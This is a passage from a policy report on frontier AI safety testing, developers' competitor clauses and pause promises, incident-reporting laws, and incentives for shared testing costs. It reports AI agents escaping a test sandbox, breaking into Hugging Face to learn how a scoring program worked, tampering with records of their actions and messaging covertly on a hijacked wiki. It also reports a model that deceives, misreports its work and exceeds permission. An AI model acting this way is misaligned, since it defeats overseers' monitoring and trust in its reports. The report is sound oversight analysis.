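Goldman and Kahn add that other companies had published safety reports months after a release or not at all. However, there is much less evidence about how long Google, xAI, Meta and the Chinese developers spend on testing. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, argues that Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI company) have huge incentives to ignore safety concerns because they are behind. That fits the race experiment described earlier, but Jackson does not identify any test that these companies skipped. PYMNTS's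 *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasts the two companies' speed, which is weak evidence of how well Meta tests.

A lack of reports that a company is cutting safety work could mean that it tests carefully or that its staff do not talk to journalists. When developers publish their models' weights, as many Chinese ones do, officials can at least test the released version themselves without asking permission, but only once the model is public.

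### OpenAI's competitor clause

OpenAI's 2025 framework has a competitor clause. If another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements, on four conditions:

1. It must first rigorously confirm that the risks have actually changed.
2. It must publicly acknowledge that it is making an adjustment.
3. It must judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
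4. It must keep its safeguards "more protective", presumably than the rival's.

Only the second condition is easy for an outsider to check. OpenAI judges the other three itself, and its leadership can reject the advice of its internal safety group.

A rival's careless release makes the third condition easier to meet. If criminals can already use one dangerous model, a second may add little to the overall risk. A third company could then make the same argument, citing two models. The fourth condition is a weak limit. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 95% of dangerous requests and a rival's stop 60%. OpenAI could let its own figure fall to 65% and still be more protective, so the third condition would be nearly the only limit on how far it could weaken its safeguards.

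Critics saw the clause as an admission. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, told Goldman and Kahn that "the race to the bottom is speeding up", and the AI critic Gary Marcus said that competitive pressure was what really governed OpenAI's decisions. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, complained that the new framework no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, which are existing models given extra training for a particular purpose. This matters for the second indicator in the table, because fine-tuning can make the version on sale differ from the tested one. Adler was still glad overall that OpenAI had updated the framework, and other experts praised its clearer risk categories.

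A public clause with conditions is better than a promise that a company quietly drops under pressure. Because OpenAI has to announce any adjustment, officials have a specific event to watch for. They can also see from the clause that OpenAI's standards depend partly on the least careful frontier developer.

The clause may change. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document for its legal duties and said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). By August it was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds that largely dated from 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Officials should check whether the new version keeps all four conditions.

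### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's first safety framework, published in 2023, went further than OpenAI's. The company promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic still described its policy this way in May 2025, but in February 2026 it replaced the policy and dropped the promise.

The old promise already let Anthropic loosen its restrictions, but at first only in an extreme emergency, for example if a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version let it lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent protection. According to Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the new policy starts with weaker safeguards for future models and promises to strengthen them only if rivals do so or if Anthropic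 has a clear lead. Previously, Anthropic started with strong safeguards and could weaken them if rivals did not follow. It did not lower the safeguards it already had in place when it made the change.

An appendix to the current policy, which took effect in July 2026, sets out what Anthropic will do in three situations. "Highly capable" here means meeting the company's threshold for automated AI research.

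| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Will it delay its models? |
|---|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To require a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk | Yes, until it has the argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or about to have one, can make such an argument | To match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it catches up |
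| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

None of these promises requires Anthropic to wait in a close race against a careless rival. If a competitor is about to build a highly capable model without a good argument for its safety, neither promise to delay applies, because Anthropic has no clear lead and not every competitor is careful. A race to the bottom is most likely in this situation. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in cases the appendix does not cover, but it does not promise to pause.

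The second promise also becomes less likely to apply as the number of rivals grows. Suppose each rival independently has an 80% chance of being able to make a strong argument. The chance that all of them can is 64% with two rivals but only 33% with five.

Uncertainty also makes delay less likely. The first two promises require clear or strong evidence about competitors, and Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. A government testing body that has seen several developers' models might be able to supply some of that evidence, if the developers agreed to share it.

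Anthropic declared in November 2026 that its threshold for automated research had been met, so one of the first two situations may already apply or may soon. Officials could ask Anthropic which situation it thinks it is in, and why.

### The argument over dropping the promise

Anthropic defends the change as a response to a collective action problem, in which one company's restraint achieves little unless others join in. It argues that if one developer stops to build safeguards while others carry on, those with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful developer can no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic adds that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it was preparing for a choice between pausing and falling behind that it had not yet faced.

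Anthropic gave further reasons in February. Its thresholds had proved ambiguous, government action had been slow, and some of the safeguards it had planned for stronger models might be impossible for one company to build. For example, security good enough to stop the most capable state hackers does not yet exist and would probably need help from national security agencies. Semafor reported that an Anthropic executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

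Much of the criticism is about trust. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on, making future agreements between developers and governments harder. He quotes Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who once told a sceptic that the conditions for pausing were "very clear". He also quotes Oliver Habryka, who recalls employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Habryka thinks the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that the company should still be held accountable for making the promise.

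Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, replies that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might revise it if rivals did not make similar commitments. Karnofsky, who led the policy's rewrite, accepts that readers could easily have thought the policy was binding. Sam Bowman, also of Anthropic, told critics that the company had misjudged how the political environment would develop. Bowman thinks the new commitments still matter because they let third parties verify more about the risks.

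Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to view it more favourably. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they think an honest statement of limits is better than a promise the company will not keep. The old rule also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could have triggered very expensive safeguards or a pause. For a government that depends on developers for warning, this is a strong argument for the new policy. Officials can learn from its regular risk reports that a model is dangerous even when Anthropic goes ahead with it.

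But such a warning does nothing to slow the danger. Williams and Freund also think it would attract less attention than a pause, and they worry that other developers will use Anthropic's example as an excuse to weaken their own promises. Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress, and independent review is required only in narrow circumstances.

### Reading a policy's history

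A list of past changes to a policy can help officials tell a sensible revision from a convenient one. In October 2024 Anthropic extended the maximum time between full assessments of a model's dangers from three months to six. Anthropic explained this apparent cut by saying that the shorter interval had made staff rush through frequent tests when they could have been doing more thorough ones. The explanation is plausible, and officials could check it by asking whether the later assessments were more thorough.

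Another change deserves more suspicion because Anthropic narrowed a security requirement shortly before it took effect. On 14 May 2025, the company removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers that its next level of security had to withstand, and it activated that level later the same month. Anthropic argued, perhaps rightly, that the main biological danger came from many users getting around a model's safeguards, so theft by a few employees would add little risk.

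Later changes strengthened some rules and weakened others. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, the power to demand external review of a risk report. In July it committed to disclosing every redaction, but it also narrowed the group of staff who must receive the full report, from all those with regular clearance to at least 200 employees. An official would therefore learn more from asking whether a change makes a duty easier to meet, and whether the company was about to miss that duty, than from counting changes.

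### When OpenAI held a model back

OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence against a simple race to the bottom. The company had planned to put the model into ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October 2026, but on 28 September it confirmed that it had cancelled the release because the model had fallen short in alignment tests, according to the Otago Daily Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns*.

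GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive than its predecessor and did not always report accurately what it had done. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* says that it also went ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools when that could be unsafe. In CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, describes a trade-off between staying within a task's limits and avoiding "laziness". The model gave up less easily than earlier models when it met an obstacle, which made it better at its work but probably also more likely to exceed its authority.

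The decision had a commercial cost. OpenAI announced it the day before its annual developer conference, and Jackson notes that some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models. The week before, OpenAI had also paused training of its most advanced models until it had better safeguards, according to Beaumont (2026) in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*.

In August, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it intended to release. Mint's *OpenAI pauses some work on new AI model over cybersecurity concerns* describes that month's slowdown as one of the first times a developer had publicly held back development over security. OpenAI's new monitoring added about 20% computing overhead, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. Amelia Glaese, a vice-president at OpenAI, said in Business Today's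 *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* that work would stay stopped for "as long as it takes" to meet the new requirements.

In November OpenAI wrote that its stricter requirements, including stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training, were slowing its releases. Delayed products support that statement. Public calls for restraint are weaker evidence, because a company can make them without changing what it does. OpenAI's chief scientist called for an industry slowdown in September, and on the same day the company reported that its AI agents were doing 3.1 workdays of work for each human workday, according to *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* (Constantin, 2026).

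The Astra decision supports only limited conclusions, for several reasons. OpenAI had suffered months of embarrassing incidents, including the break-in at Hugging Face, and its executives were about to face political pressure in Washington. Jackson points to signs that investors were reacting badly to safety worries, so releasing a faulty model might have cost more than holding it back. OpenAI said the model had done worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, but Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* notes that press reports did not identify them. That made it hard for outsiders to judge how bad the results were.

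Customers would also notice these faults, since a coding assistant that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work is a bad product as well as a dangerous one. The decision therefore shows that OpenAI will give up a launch over behaviour that could harm its users, but not whether it would do so over a capability that users like and that mainly endangers other people.

Jackson thinks OpenAI was right to pause training but that no private company should make that decision, because a rival with lower standards could take advantage of the delay. OpenAI raises a similar concern in InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), saying that the pause set it back against competitors and that it had to decide without knowing whether other developers applied comparable standards.

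Anthropic has also slowed down. According to InfoCom, it delayed the first stage of training for new advanced models by six weeks and told reporters that the decision was unrelated to any security incident. Mowshowitz had promised to admit being wrong if Anthropic paused for an extended period at significant cost. Six weeks might count as an extended period, but the cost of the delay is unclear.

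In October 2026 Anthropic also announced, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, that it had suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations because Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites. This makes testing safer for everyone else but somewhat hinders Anthropic's own work. It may also make some tests less realistic, because testing in a closed environment cannot reveal everything a model might do with internet access after release. A developer that tests more carefully can therefore learn less from its tests.

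### How far competition is to blame

Testers' accounts from 2025 and 2026 agree that some testing windows have shrunk from weeks or months to days. The evidence that competition caused this is weaker. It comes partly from anonymous sources, who may be well informed but whom outsiders cannot question. The companies have also made public statements, but most do not address testing time. Anthropic has said that competition led it to drop its promise to pause, and OpenAI wrote a competitor clause into its framework, but neither has said that it cut a particular test because a rival was about to release a model.

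More frequent releases would shorten testing windows even if a company's total testing effort stayed the same. If a developer goes from two releases a year to eight and keeps the same number of testers, each release gets a quarter of the testing time. Developers may release more often because of competition, or because better training methods produce useful improvements more often. New benchmarks and computing are also expensive, which would limit testing even in a less competitive industry.

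For every major release, officials could record the length of the testing window and the number of days to the nearest release by a rival. If windows are regularly shorter when a rival is about to launch, competition is probably part of the cause. Studies of garages and rating agencies used the same kind of comparison. There are few frontier releases each year, so officials would have to combine figures from several developers and wait for enough cases. They would also need to allow for the size of each update, since small updates need less testing.

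It is even harder to tell whether shorter tests have caused harm. No public case clearly shows a developer shortening a test, missing a danger that the full test would have found, and then releasing a model that did serious damage. This is only mildly reassuring, because such a case could easily stay hidden.

The break-in at Hugging Face does not fill the gap, because it happened during testing, and more days of testing before release would not have prevented it. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, argued afterwards that public release "is just no longer the important barrier for harm", Axios reported. If he is right, officials who measure only the time between the final tests and release are measuring the wrong period, and need to know what happens inside the company months earlier.

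## Getting warning from developers in time

A government can learn what happens inside a developer from government testers, legally required reports, outside reviewers and employees. An incident in July 2026 makes it possible to compare these sources. While OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, some of them broke out of the test and into Hugging Face's systems. The two companies later published enough dates to work out when a warning could have reached a government.

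### The Hugging Face break-in

Most of the dates in the table come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports the June alert. The agents are copies of OpenAI's models, each working alone on a task.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 26 May | An agent reaches the internet without permission; a team at OpenAI notices such activity at about this time |
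| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff decide that the test can continue |
| 5 July | After an outage that the agents caused, OpenAI opens a security investigation, repairs some weaknesses and then resumes testing |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its own models were responsible |
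| 21 July | OpenAI confirms this publicly |

OpenAI had about 46 days from the first sign to the main intrusion, and 14 days from the June alert. According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the July outage did not know how significant the earlier activity was. If an official had asked them in the first week of July whether anything was seriously wrong, they might sincerely have said no.

Hugging Face found the intruders itself. The company wrote in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had told law enforcement but did not know which model had attacked it. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as an ordinary customer, to ask whether OpenAI's own data was safe. A spokesperson said in KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*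 that OpenAI also spoke to law enforcement and other authorities, but the article does not give a date. The first official to hear of the break-in may therefore have heard from the victim, who could describe the attack but not name the developer.

### What the reporting laws require

California, New York and the European Union have each passed a law that makes developers report serious incidents. The EU's AI Act sets general duties, and its Code of Practice, which developers can choose to sign, adds detail such as deadlines. In the table, a model's size means the number of arithmetic operations used to train it.

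| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; most duties apply only if yearly revenue exceeds $500 million | Large developers of frontier models | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 operations |
| What counts as an incident | Deaths, injuries or catastrophic harm, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that shows a greater risk of catastrophe | In the 2025 bill, also events that show an increased risk of critical harm | Serious harm to people, rights, property, the environment or critical infrastructure; the Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches |
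| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm |
| Models used only inside the company | Incidents count, and large developers regularly send the state summaries of their risk assessments | In the 2025 bill, theft and escape count, and both can happen before release | Duties begin when a model goes on the market |
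| Whistleblowers | Protects employees who work on the risk of such incidents | No protection of its own | EU whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the Act since August 2026 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect in January 2027 | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 |

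The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. It also requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks, so an if-then commitment is legally binding in California while it remains in a developer's framework. A developer can change its framework but must publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

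This rule gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's own framework required. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but admitted that the wording was ambiguous.

SB 53 gives governments little warning before a release. A developer can publish its safety report on the day the model goes on sale. Summaries of risks from internal use can arrive earlier, but developers send them only every three months, or on another schedule they consider reasonable. They cover only what the developer chose to assess, and the law exempts them, along with incident reports, from public records requests. California may pass incident reports to the federal government, but the law does not mention foreign governments, so AISI would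 need its own arrangement.

The EU could fine a developer with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion up to €600 million, while California could fine it at most $1 million per violation. Only California's attorney general can sue over a violation, and for a company of that size, the bad publicity from a lawsuit matters more than the fine.

Federal law could still override the state laws. The US government has opposed state regulation of frontier AI, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, and in December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. But an executive order cannot repeal a state law, and in September 2026 Mission Local reported that the United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law. According to Ziosi's *Trust but Verify* (2026), California was still working out in November how to apply SB 53,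 which has inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois.

SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. California may also let developers follow a federal reporting rule instead, if that rule is at least as strict. The federal rule would not have to require reports to California, so the state could stop receiving warnings directly from developers even if it never lost a court case.

### The laws against the clock

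None of the three laws clearly required OpenAI to report the break-in. Jonathan Snow, a senior official in the California office that receives the reports, told a hearing on 10 August that the incident "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. Nobody had reported deaths, injuries or a billion dollars of damage.

The case for reporting is stronger under SB 53's provision on deception, which covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, except in a test designed to bring out that behaviour. OpenAI's test was designed to bring out hacking, and outside reviewers later found that the agents had also tampered with records of their own actions. A lawyer could argue that this deception was reportable. But it was mainly aimed at the program that scored the test, which may not count as a control, and it would also have to show a materially higher risk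 of catastrophe.

New York's law might have covered the break-in if it had been in force. In September 2025, the bill's definition included events that had not yet caused harm, such as a model escaping or acting without a user's request, according to San Francisco Public Press. Amendments agreed when the governor signed the bill that December brought it closer to SB 53, so officials should check how much of that definition remains in the final text.

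In Europe, whether OpenAI had to report the break-in depends on which model did what. The model mainly responsible was an internal research model that OpenAI never put on the market, so the duty to report may not cover it, as The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out. But agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI did release, also took part. If Sol was already on sale in the EU in July, OpenAI may have had to report Sol's role.

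If all three laws had applied, the report date would have depended on which event started the reporting period. The table uses the Code's five-day deadline for cybersecurity breaches.

| Event that starts the clock | New York, 72 hours | EU Code, 5 days | California, 15 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| First internet access, 26 May | 29 May | 31 May | 10 June |
| Monitoring alert, 27 June | 30 June | 2 July | 12 July |
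| OpenAI traces the break-in to its models, 20 July | 23 July | 25 July | 4 August |

If the reporting deadlines had run from 20 July, every report would have arrived after OpenAI's public announcement. If they had run from the June alert, New York and Europe would have received a report before the break-in, but California's would not have been due until the second day of the break-in. Shorter deadlines therefore achieve little unless the law also covers early signs.

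If developers had to report early signs, the office receiving the reports would need enough skilled staff to pick out the few that matter, because models under test often take shortcuts that their developers did not intend. Ziosi lists how to sort incident reports among the first decisions California has to make, and also wants the state to make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents.

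In August, OpenAI itself proposed extending SB 53 to models in training or evaluation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Developers would have to watch for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. The break-in at Hugging Face would clearly qualify, but the signs in May might not, because the agents had reached the internet and had not yet broken into anyone's systems.

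Another incident would probably fall outside the proposal too. In the spring, OpenAI agents took over a disused German-language wiki and exchanged messages there for two months, writing about 18,000 posts but stealing nothing. OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September, weeks after its leadership had learned of it, and later sent the European Commission a report. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, the Commission would not say when the report arrived, so outsiders cannot judge whether OpenAI sent it "without undue delay". Outside researchers had discovered the takeover, and a duty to report does not help if the developer has not noticed anything.

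Lawmakers will keep finding cases that their definitions missed. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock recommend definitions that officials can update faster than a legislature can amend a statute. SB 53 only partly does this. From January 2027, a state department must recommend changes each year to the definitions of a frontier model and its developer, but the Legislature still has to pass them, and the department doesn't have to review the definition of an incident.

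### Testing before release and during training

AISI and CAISI can find a dangerous capability without relying on the developer's account, and can compare several companies' models using the same tests. But they can't start until a developer gives them a model. The US scheme's 30-day period before release would never have begun for the research model behind the break-in, because OpenAI never meant to release it.

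Testing during training would cover such models. Suppose a training run lasts 90 days, the model gains a dangerous ability on day 40, and a round of tests takes five days. Testers who start a round every 14 days would begin one on day 42 and have evidence on day 47, while testers who wait for the finished model would have it on day 95. The earlier warning requires six extra rounds of testing. A government could reduce this work by running a few quick tests each time and the full set only when scores rise sharply.

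OpenAI's investigation suggests that repeated tests can also reveal changes in behaviour. OpenAI found that unauthorised communication between agents became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. Testers who sampled the run regularly might have seen the increase. But testers in May could easily have missed it, because OpenAI found it only afterwards, with monitoring tools it had improved using what it learned from the incident.

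The final test is still necessary after a good result during training, because the finished model may be able to do something the half-trained one could not. Tests before release also examine a model much closer to the one the public will use. A government that can run only one round of tests should probably test the finished model if the company plans to sell it, and the most capable model in internal use if it does not.

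Developers have stronger reasons to refuse access during training, because testers would see unfinished products and could learn about training methods that rivals would like to copy. To limit this, government testers could work on the developer's premises, with security clearances, and take away only their results. The testers would also need their own strong containment, since OpenAI's models broke out during a safety test in which some safeguards had been deliberately reduced, and a government running similar tests would face a similar risk.

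Testing before release depends on developers' goodwill, as AISI found when it lost access for 17 days. Testing during training depends on it even more, because a training run is easier to hide than a product launch. SB 53 does not give the state a right to test models. The EU AI Act lets the Commission demand access to a model in some circumstances, but its duties for developers begin only when the model goes on the market. For now, officials who want to test during training will have to negotiate for access, ideally with a written agreement on how often they get it and which models it includes.

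### What outside reviewers add

Outside reviewers usually arrive too late to warn anyone, but they can correct a developer's explanation. After the break-in, OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to study what the models had done. In July OpenAI (2026) had said that the models were looking for solutions to the test. The reviewers found that the agents already knew how to produce the answers and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program worked, so that they could pass off their answers as honest solutions. Forlini reports that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages and 700 of them joined the attack.

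The difference matters to a government because a developer can look in its records for models that cheat to get answers, but if models also alter those records, the records become weaker evidence that nothing went wrong.

OpenAI limited what the reviewers could examine. They studied the period from 7 to 13 July according to Forlini, or from 26 June to 13 July according to Mission Local. Both periods exclude the warning signs in May. The reviewers also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had responded. Their report covered the models' behaviour thoroughly but contained little about how the company had behaved, which an official would most want to know when deciding whether to trust OpenAI's next warning.

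Developers can also limit what the public learns from a review. Anthropic, for example, redacted much of METR's study of its research. Governments should therefore ask for unredacted versions of such reviews.

Reviewers still need the developer's permission. SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they use outside assessors, but it does not require an audit. A bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024 would have required one every year. In September 2026 the state created a register of AI auditors and standards for their independence, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. The White House accord also calls for outside auditors. A government that wants earlier warning could ask reviewers to tell it about an urgent danger as soon as they find it, without waiting for the company to approve a report.

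### What employees can tell a government

Employees can give the earliest warning. In late May, a team at OpenAI saw agents reaching the internet, when no outside tester or reviewer was looking. If a team member had told an official who understood the danger, a government could have learned of this about six weeks before the break-in. But the team may not have thought the activity important enough to report outside the company, and an employee often sees only part of a problem.

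SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Late amendments narrowed the protection to this group, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). An engineer who finds a problem while maintaining servers may therefore have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of violations. That law is less useful when the danger is serious but the company has broken no rule.

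Even protected employees must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated SB 53 or poses a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk. The team that noticed the activity in May might have struggled to meet this standard.

Within those limits, the protection is fairly strong. A developer cannot use a contract to stop such an employee from going to the state attorney general or a federal authority. If the employee sues and shows that the report contributed to a punishment, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports, update the employee every month and share the reports with their directors every quarter, so a director might learn of an urgent danger up to three months late unless the company moves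 faster than the law requires.

An employee who talks to an outside evaluator is in a less certain position. Suppose a developer fires a safety researcher after such a conversation. The developer says the researcher broke its rules on sensitive information, while the researcher says the conversation was part of the job and the developer wanted to hide a safety problem.

Outsiders might be unable to tell who is right. A developer has good reasons to protect information that could help a rival or a hacker, and employees do sometimes break reasonable rules. But whoever is right, if other employees cannot tell which conversations with an evaluator are allowed, some will say less, and the evaluator will not know what it has missed.

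SB 53 would not remove this uncertainty, because it protects disclosures to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not to a private evaluator such as METR. Officials could ask each developer to put in writing what its staff may tell an evaluator, and extend legal protection to government-approved evaluators. They could also give employees a secure way to contact a government testing body directly. The people who answer would need enough technical knowledge to recognise a report like the one OpenAI's team could have made in May, and the authority to ask the developer about it the same day without revealing who had called.

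## Making safety testing a cost that all developers share

A developer that reports a danger and delays a release to deal with it may lose customers to a rival that does neither. If that happens often, careful developers will learn to report less. Governments can prevent this by making every frontier developer bear roughly the same testing costs, so that none gains an advantage by skipping tests.

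The earlier game between two developers suggests how much pressure this takes. With the original payoffs, a developer should test fully only if it is more than two-thirds sure that its rival will. Suppose that cutting tests also carries an expected penalty of 0.5 (the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of incurring it). The developer then only needs to be more than one-third sure. Once the expected penalty exceeds 1, testing fully is the better choice whatever the rival does, so neither developer needs to trust the other.

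### What each instrument changes

| Instrument | What it changes for the developer | Who must enforce it | How a developer could evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required tests | Skipping tests no longer saves time | A public body that can hold up a release | Call a new model a minor update, or change it after the test |
| Outside audits | Skipped tests are more likely to come to light | Auditors, and a public body that licenses them | Choose a lenient auditor, or limit what it sees |
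| Waiting periods | Having a stronger model first is worth less | Someone inside the company who can see internal use | Split one large advance into several small ones |
| Liability and insurance | The developer pays for harm, or for risk through premiums | Courts and insurers | Hold too few assets to pay, or keep poor records |
| Purchasing conditions | Careful developers win customers | Government departments and other large buyers | Sell to someone else |
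| Antitrust permission | A developer can check that its rivals are careful too | Competition authorities | Break the agreement secretly, or use it to fix prices |

Required tests come closest to making all developers share the burden of safety testing. A developer that must hand over its model 45 days before release gains little by finishing its own tests in five days. But the rule has to cover every frontier developer, and someone must be able to stop a release.

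Audits make skipped tests more likely to be discovered, but they do little unless developers are then penalised. The FRONTIER Act, a bill that six members of the House introduced in July 2026, would create an under secretary of commerce who could license independent organisations to assess developers, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Licensing alone would not make auditors strict, just as it did not make New York's garages strict. A government could instead assign an auditor to each developer and fund the audits with a levy on all developers.

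Liability works best when companies can pay for the harm they cause. Suppose skipping a test adds a 1-in-1,000 chance of a $100 billion disaster. The expected harm is $100 million, but a developer with assets of $2 billion can lose no more than that, so its expected loss is only $2 million. Compulsory insurance would narrow this gap only if insurers could price the risk. Senate negotiators have discussed a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they take reasonable steps to prevent harm. Reuters could not establish what would count as reasonable (*US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, 2026). Without a standard, a court would have to decide after a disaster how much testing had been enough.

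A government can attach conditions to its own purchases without creating a new regulator. For example, it might buy only models that an independent evaluator has had at least 30 days to test. The condition could cover foreign and open-weight models too, but a developer that earns most of its money from private customers could ignore it.

Rivals that agree to delay their products may look like a cartel under competition law, even if their purpose is safety. The lawmakers behind the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois have asked developers for an independently verified agreement to slow down until safety research catches up (Senator Scott Wiener's office, *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*). A narrow legal permission could let developers agree on minimum testing times and share information about incidents, while still forbidding them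 to discuss prices or customers. This would make cooperation possible, but some developers might still gain by breaking the agreement.

### How large a fine has to be

Suppose that releasing a model early is worth $200 million to a developer and that the authorities detect one breach in four. If G is the gain, q the chance of detection and F the fine, a company that cares only about money will obey when

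qF > G, or F > G/q.

Here G/q is $200 million ÷ 0.25, so the fine must exceed $800 million.

Current American fines are far below that. At the same rate of detection, California's maximum of $1 million per violation would cost the developer $250,000 on average, and New York's $3 million for a repeat violation would cost $750,000. The EU's maximum of 3% of worldwide turnover reaches $800 million only for companies with a turnover of at least about $27 billion. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) puts Anthropic's value when it went public in November at about $1.5 trillion, so California's maximum fine is less than a millionth of that.

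Fines in proposed laws can also be too small. In July 2026 Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would make developers give the National Security Agency access to a frontier model at least 21 days before release. Warner (2026), *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, sets a fine of at least $100,000 for each day a model is on the market in breach of the rule. At that minimum, a developer that released a model 21 days early would pay $2.1 million, and the fine would take almost 22 years to reach $800 million. A court could impose more. But the developer would have seven days after a formal notice to withdraw the model and hand over access, so it might pay no fine and keep what it had earned.

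Better detection reduces the fine that a government needs. If auditors caught four breaches in five, a fine above $250 million would be enough in this example. A regulator could also suspend sales instead of imposing a fine. Suppose the developer gains the $200 million by selling the model 40 days early, at $5 million a day. If auditors caught one breach in four, the regulator would have to keep the model off the market for more than 160 days, assuming each of those days also costs the developer $5 million.

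These figures leave out damage to a company's reputation, which would lower the fine needed, and overconfidence, which would raise it. A large fine can also make developers hide bad test results. The penalty should therefore apply to skipping a test or concealing its result, and never to reporting that a model is dangerous.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (his administration's term for AI) with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Infosecurity Magazine describes four layers of control:

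1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and makes sure that they do not hack into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the monitoring works and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and oversees the repairs.

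The companies agreed on dates when they met officials on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December, each is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce how it will put the controls in place. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies may hire auditors a month before there are standards to audit against. They also "will aim" to have the board committees review compliance by 31 January.

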